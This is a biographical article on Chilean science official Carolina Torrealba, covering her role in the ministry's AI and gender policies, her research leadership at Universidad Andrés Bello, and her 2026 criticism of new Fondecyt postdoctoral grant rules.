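The 2024 update focused on governance and ethics, which Semanario Local reported was the only axis open to revision in that year's consultation. The new version had 177 actions, 100 of them due before Boric left office, with a progress check every six months, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con más de 100 acciones comprometidas para 2026, ministra de Ciencia presenta* (2024).

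### Torrealba and artificial intelligence

Torrealba's connection with the AI policy is much looser than with the gender policy, which names her as a drafter. The consultation draft by Arancibia, Ávila and colleagues, *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, lists her on its opening page as undersecretary, below Couve. It names José A. Guridi as coordinator and credits the writing to the ministry's "Equipo Futuro", a team whose job was to help the state anticipate change. In the final version, Arancibia and colleagues add Carlos Ávila as a second coordinator and Jacinta Girardi as a drafter. Neither version lists Torrealba as a drafter.

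She attended the launch as a guest, along with senators, academics and technology entrepreneurs, according to Semanario Local. She may have commented on drafts, but there is no evidence that she shaped the policy's content.

Torrealba is also not known to have commented on AI itself, in office or since. The closest is her summary in the management report for 2021, where she lists the policy's publication among the year's achievements and the completion of its action plan among the tasks for 2022. The summary does not indicate whether she thought the technology promising or dangerous.

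*Undersecretary of Science warns of "advances and dangers" of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 article by the Universidad de Chile's Center for Mathematical Modeling, is about Carolina Gainza, who succeeded Torrealba. Readers could easily credit Torrealba with Gainza's opinions because the two women share a first name and held the same office.

### Departure

Torrealba's summary also listed the work left for the next government. Two bills were unfinished, one on tax incentives for research and the other on technology transfer. The public technological institutes needed closer ties with the ministry, and the action plans on gender and AI had barely begun.

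At the end of 2021 the undersecretariat had 104 staff, three times as many as two years before, and had moved out of La Moneda into its own offices.

Torrealba resigned with effect from 11 March 2022, the day Boric succeeded Piñera. Chilean undersecretaries normally leave with the president who appointed them.

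## Universidad Andrés Bello and the debate on science funding, 2022 to 2026

Torrealba joined Universidad Andrés Bello (UNAB) in 2022 as vice-rector for research and doctoral studies and still held the post in August 2026. UNAB is a private university that opened in 1988 and has about 66,000 students, most of them in Santiago, Viña del Mar and Concepción. The setting was familiar to her because her old institute ran a doctorate with UNAB, and two members of the university's 2022 board, Juan Antonio Guzmán and Manuel Krauskopf, were former presidents of CONICYT, ANID's predecessor.

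Her office promotes basic and applied research in all faculties, helps transfer the results to companies and public bodies, and is responsible for the doctoral programmes. Since 2024 it has given the university a yearly public account of its work, much as the ministry does for the country.

### Research at UNAB during her tenure

UNAB's *Anuario/Memoria* for 2022 and UNAB's *Anuario 2025* give the following figures.

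| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Academics doing research | 318 | 411 |
| Papers in Scopus | more than 1,200 | 1,652 |
| Papers in Web of Science | more than 1,000 | 1,405 |
| Doctoral programmes | 14 | 15 |
| Of which accredited | 10 | 14 |
| Patent applications | 5 (in 2021) | 26 |

UNAB compiles these numbers itself, partly for promotion, and they are not always consistent. The 2025 yearbook reports that the number of researchers grew 32% over five years, but the earlier yearbook listed only 272 researchers in 2021, which would make the growth 51%. The number of papers rose mainly because there were more researchers. Output per researcher went from roughly 3.8 Scopus papers a year to 4.0.

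UNAB often claims to rank fourth in Chile for scientific output. The claim appears in a brochure (UNAB, 2024) and again in the 2025 yearbook. According to UNAB's *memoria 2014* (2023), the university first reached fourth place in 2014, before Torrealba's tenure, with 431 papers. It later fell, and UNAB (2021) reported sixth place in Web of Science and fifth in Scopus for 2019. At most, UNAB regained its earlier position under Torrealba.

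Its record with Fondecyt is similar. UNAB won 233 Fondecyt projects between 2020 and 2024 and 237 between 2021 and 2025. The total barely changed, but awards in the main competition for established researchers rose by 60% between 2021 and 2025, to 32.

The best evidence of improvement comes from outside the university, in ANID's 2025 competition for centres of national interest. UNAB won three centres as lead institution, on food systems, mental health, and transport and logistics, and had never led one before. Only the Universidad Católica won more, and the Universidad de Concepción also won three.

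It is hard to judge how much of this is Torrealba's work. Many university officials contributed to the research strategy, which the board approved in August 2022, the year she arrived. The systems biotechnology centre, one of the new centres of 2022, opened that January, while she was still undersecretary. By 2025 UNAB had 17 centres and institutes, and it is reasonable to credit her office with helping to set up the later ones.

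### Other posts and recognition

UNAB's 2022 profile of Torrealba lists her on the council of Comunidad Mujer, which campaigns for women's equality, and on the boards of the foundations Puerto de Ideas, which runs festivals of ideas, and Foro Innovación. It also credits her with leading several of the ministry's achievements, including the network of university laboratories that tested for COVID-19, but because UNAB employed her, its profile is weak evidence of her role in them.

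In February 2025 Chile's Library of the National Congress included Torrealba in a "periodic table" of 118 Chilean women scientists, one for each chemical element. Universidad Andrés Bello reported that the library chose women from ten fields for their awards, discoveries, teaching, pioneering work or efforts to make science accessible. Her entry mentions the public posts she has held, her publishing house and her book on the first experimental biologists, but no laboratory findings. It also lists her as a member of INCAR, an aquaculture research centre.

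### The Concepción lecture

In 2023 Torrealba opened the academic year at UNAB's Concepción campus with a lecture on the history of Chilean science and where it should go. According to *Dra. Carolina Torrealba* in the local newspaper El Sur, she divided that history into three periods. In the earliest, a few "almost quixotic" men and women did research with little support and laid the foundations. Between 1925 and 1965 the country built institutions, which she said culminated in CONICYT. Since then the institutions have multiplied and become more complex, and she counted the creation of the ministry among the milestones.

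She told the story to answer people who think Chilean science has stalled. Her own complaint was that Chile produces knowledge but does too little with it. She called for "much more ambitious" action to turn research into public well-being, by spreading its benefits more widely and transferring more technology. She thought companies founded on scientific research were among the most powerful ways to solve complex problems early and effectively.

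Torrealba argued for bringing more women into every discipline on grounds of justice and quality, saying that mixed teams had been "proven" to produce better work. She had made the same case in the ministry's gender policy, but "proven" overstates the evidence cited there.

She used part of the lecture to advocate for her employer, saying that no other educational project in Chile had UNAB's ambition and capacity to transform. She also said the university had created six research centres the year before, though the rector counted seven new units and the yearbook describes eight.

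### New rules for postdoctoral grants

José Antonio Kast became president on 11 March 2026 and appointed Ximena Lincolao as science minister. The biographical article *Ximena Lincolao* describes her as an educator and technology entrepreneur. Soon after taking office, she suspended the state scholarships for master's degrees abroad, which had sent 100 Chileans to foreign universities in 2025.

The larger dispute began in August, over the rules for the 2027 Fondecyt postdoctoral competition, which funds research by people who have recently finished a doctorate. Lincolao allowed up to 70% of awards to go to ten priority areas chosen by the ministry and required foreign applicants to hold permanent residence in Chile when they applied. The priority areas include mining, aquaculture, climate change, energy, artificial intelligence, space, public security and the future of work, according to OhMyGeek!'s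 *Ola de críticas a Ximena Lincolao por las bases del Fondecyt* (2026).

Reports differ on what the 70% means. García (2026), in *Carolina Torrealba, exsubsecretaria de Ciencia por Lincolao*, describes it as a maximum. Gálvez (2026), in *Bases de los Fondecyt 2027 le abren un nuevo flanco*, reports that 70% of awards would go to the priority areas. A year of weak proposals on mining would leave more money for history or pure mathematics if the 70% is a maximum, but not if it is a fixed share.

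Law 21.105 partly supports each side. It lets the ministry set the aims of grant programmes, so a minister who wants more research on copper is not obviously exceeding her powers. But Fondecyt proposals are supposed to be chosen mainly on quality, and a reserved share works against that whenever a weaker project in a favoured field beats a stronger one elsewhere.

The Council of Rectors, which represents many of the country's universities, wrote to Lincolao to object to both changes. About thirty scientific societies followed, warning of damage to the range of disciplines and to Chile's international links, according to El Mostrador's *Científicos se rebelan contra cambios al Fondecyt* (2026). A network of feminist historians argued that the rules would set back women in research because most of the priority areas were in science and engineering, according to El Clarín de Chile's *Historiadoras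 feministas cuestionan las bases del concurso Fondecyt 2027* (2026). If the historians are right, the rules also work against the gender policy that Torrealba helped write.

James McPhee, vice-rector for research at the Universidad de Chile, said in an interview that the changes were a lost opportunity to bring in first-rate talent (Corvalán, *James McPhee, de la U. de Chile, sobre cambios al Fondecyt*, 2026). His criticism is strongest against the residence rule, because people normally have to live in Chile for some time before they can obtain permanent residence. The rule therefore excludes almost anyone a laboratory might want to recruit from abroad.

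### The minister's defence

Lincolao argued that Chile should direct part of its research money towards areas of strategic need, and that people with doctorates needed better job prospects. She also pointed out that mining and aquaculture, two of the country's main industries, had historically received a small percentage of the funds.

Aisén Etcheverry, who had directed ANID while Torrealba was undersecretary and later became science minister, answered the point about mining and aquaculture. OhMyGeek! reported her view that Fondecyt is only one of the state's instruments, and that strategic industries also depend on mathematics, physics, chemistry, geology and computing. She objected to a ministry setting national priorities without the scientific community, though not to having such priorities. She also objected to using Fondecyt to pursue them, since its founding principles were to support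 every field and to choose by academic excellence.

Etcheverry makes the stronger case. A count of grants labelled "mining" leaves out the geologist and the chemist whose work a mine will use in ten years. The argument about jobs is harder to dismiss. A researcher in energy or artificial intelligence has more possible employers outside the universities than a philosopher does, and a country that pays for doctorates has a fair interest in what happens to the people who earn them. But a postdoctoral grant usually pays for more university research, so it is an indirect way to get someone a job in industry.

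### What Torrealba objected to

Torrealba entered the dispute on 23 August 2026, in García's interview with her for the magazine The Clinic. The Spanish headline means that she was speaking about Lincolao, but it can be misread as calling her a former undersecretary under Lincolao, which she never was.

She acknowledged that every society is debating how to approach the creation of knowledge, but said that discarding research with no application in sight was possibly one of the mistakes that harm a country most. In her view, people who see research only as a source of technology in the short or medium term do not understand what it does for a country.

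Her reason concerned people more than discoveries. She argued that Chile needs at least a small group thinking about every field and training professionals in every region. Academics who do research belong to an international community and bring what they learn there back to their students, in Talca or remote Aysén as well as in Santiago. She believed this had changed Chile over the past fifty years. On this view, closing off a subject also harms the teaching of everyone who would have studied it, even if its research never finds a use.

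It is a good argument for keeping every field alive, but a weaker one against priorities in general. At least 30% of the awards would still go to other subjects, and Fondecyt has other competitions besides the postdoctoral one. Torrealba would need to show that the remaining grants are too few to sustain the smaller disciplines. That is plausible for some of them, but it depends on numbers she did not give.

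She also criticised the lack of a long-term institutional strategy. Her sharpest remark was that if the agenda behind the changes was to close the ministry, she would rather "we open that agenda". She was calling for a public debate and did not accuse the government of planning a closure. She had some grounds for suspicion, since The Clinic had reported in July that ministry staff distrusted their superiors after a round of dismissals, but by early December there was no public sign of a plan to abolish the ministry.

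Torrealba also had an institutional interest in the outcome, though this doesn't make her argument wrong. She was speaking for a university as well as from experience in government. UNAB won 60 Fondecyt projects in 2025, of which 32 were for established researchers, 19 were for people starting independent careers, and the other nine were presumably postdoctoral grants. About a quarter of its doctoral students were foreigners, some of whom would probably graduate without permanent residence.

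### Applied research in 2023 and 2026

In 2026 Torrealba defended research with no visible use, although her remarks in Concepción three years earlier might have suggested that she would sympathise with Lincolao. She had said then that she wanted Chilean science to do much more for the public, and she had praised UNAB for aiming to transfer its research to society.

The two positions are compatible. In Concepción she proposed technology transfer and new companies as ways to use knowledge that researchers had already produced, while in The Clinic she discussed which researchers should get money. Her government funded both, supporting research-based companies through Startup Ciencia, a separate programme, and leaving Fondecyt open to all fields. It also set aside money for particular subjects, including COVID-19 and gender inequality, so her record is close to Etcheverry's position that priorities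 are acceptable but belong in other programmes.

But her emphasis shifted. In the lecture, she did not mention that, because public money is limited, more spending on transfer might leave less for basic research. The 2026 interview is closer to the view she held before taking office, that science should not serve the economy.

### The ministry by December 2026

On 12 August, Lincolao said she would proceed with the rules, as the Instituto de Chile, which groups the national academies, invited her to answer the criticisms directly (Corvalán, 2026, *Procederemos con las bases*). By early December, there was no sign that she had withdrawn or softened the rules.

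By then Lincolao had trouble inside the government. On 30 October she went to the Interior Ministry to complain that someone was spreading word of an "artificial crisis" between her and her undersecretary, Carolina Rossi. According to T13's *La larga espera de Lincolao en un pasillo de La Moneda* (2026), the interior minister, Claudio Alvarado, did not meet with her, and she had also fallen out with the president's advisers.

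Rossi resigned in November. 24 Horas' *Ministra Lincolao y segunda salida de subsecretario de Ciencia* (2026) noted that she was the second undersecretary of science to leave in the eight months since Lincolao took office. Torrealba had stayed for more than three years, from when she was named in December 2018 until Piñera left office in March 2022. Cooperativa's *Lincolao tras renuncia de su subsecretaria* (2026) attributed Rossi's departure to differences over the direction of the science agenda. Lincolao defended the restructuring of her team and said that disruption sometimes brings a little discomfort. Two days later, she denied in El Dínamo's *Si fuese todo calmadito…* (2026) that she had any differences with Rossi.

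Lincolao ruled out resigning. She was still minister on 1 December, when *Ministra, ¿qué problema queremos resolver?* (2026), a column in the online newspaper El Mostrador, asked her what problem she was trying to solve and warned that a technologically sophisticated solution is not necessarily an effective one.
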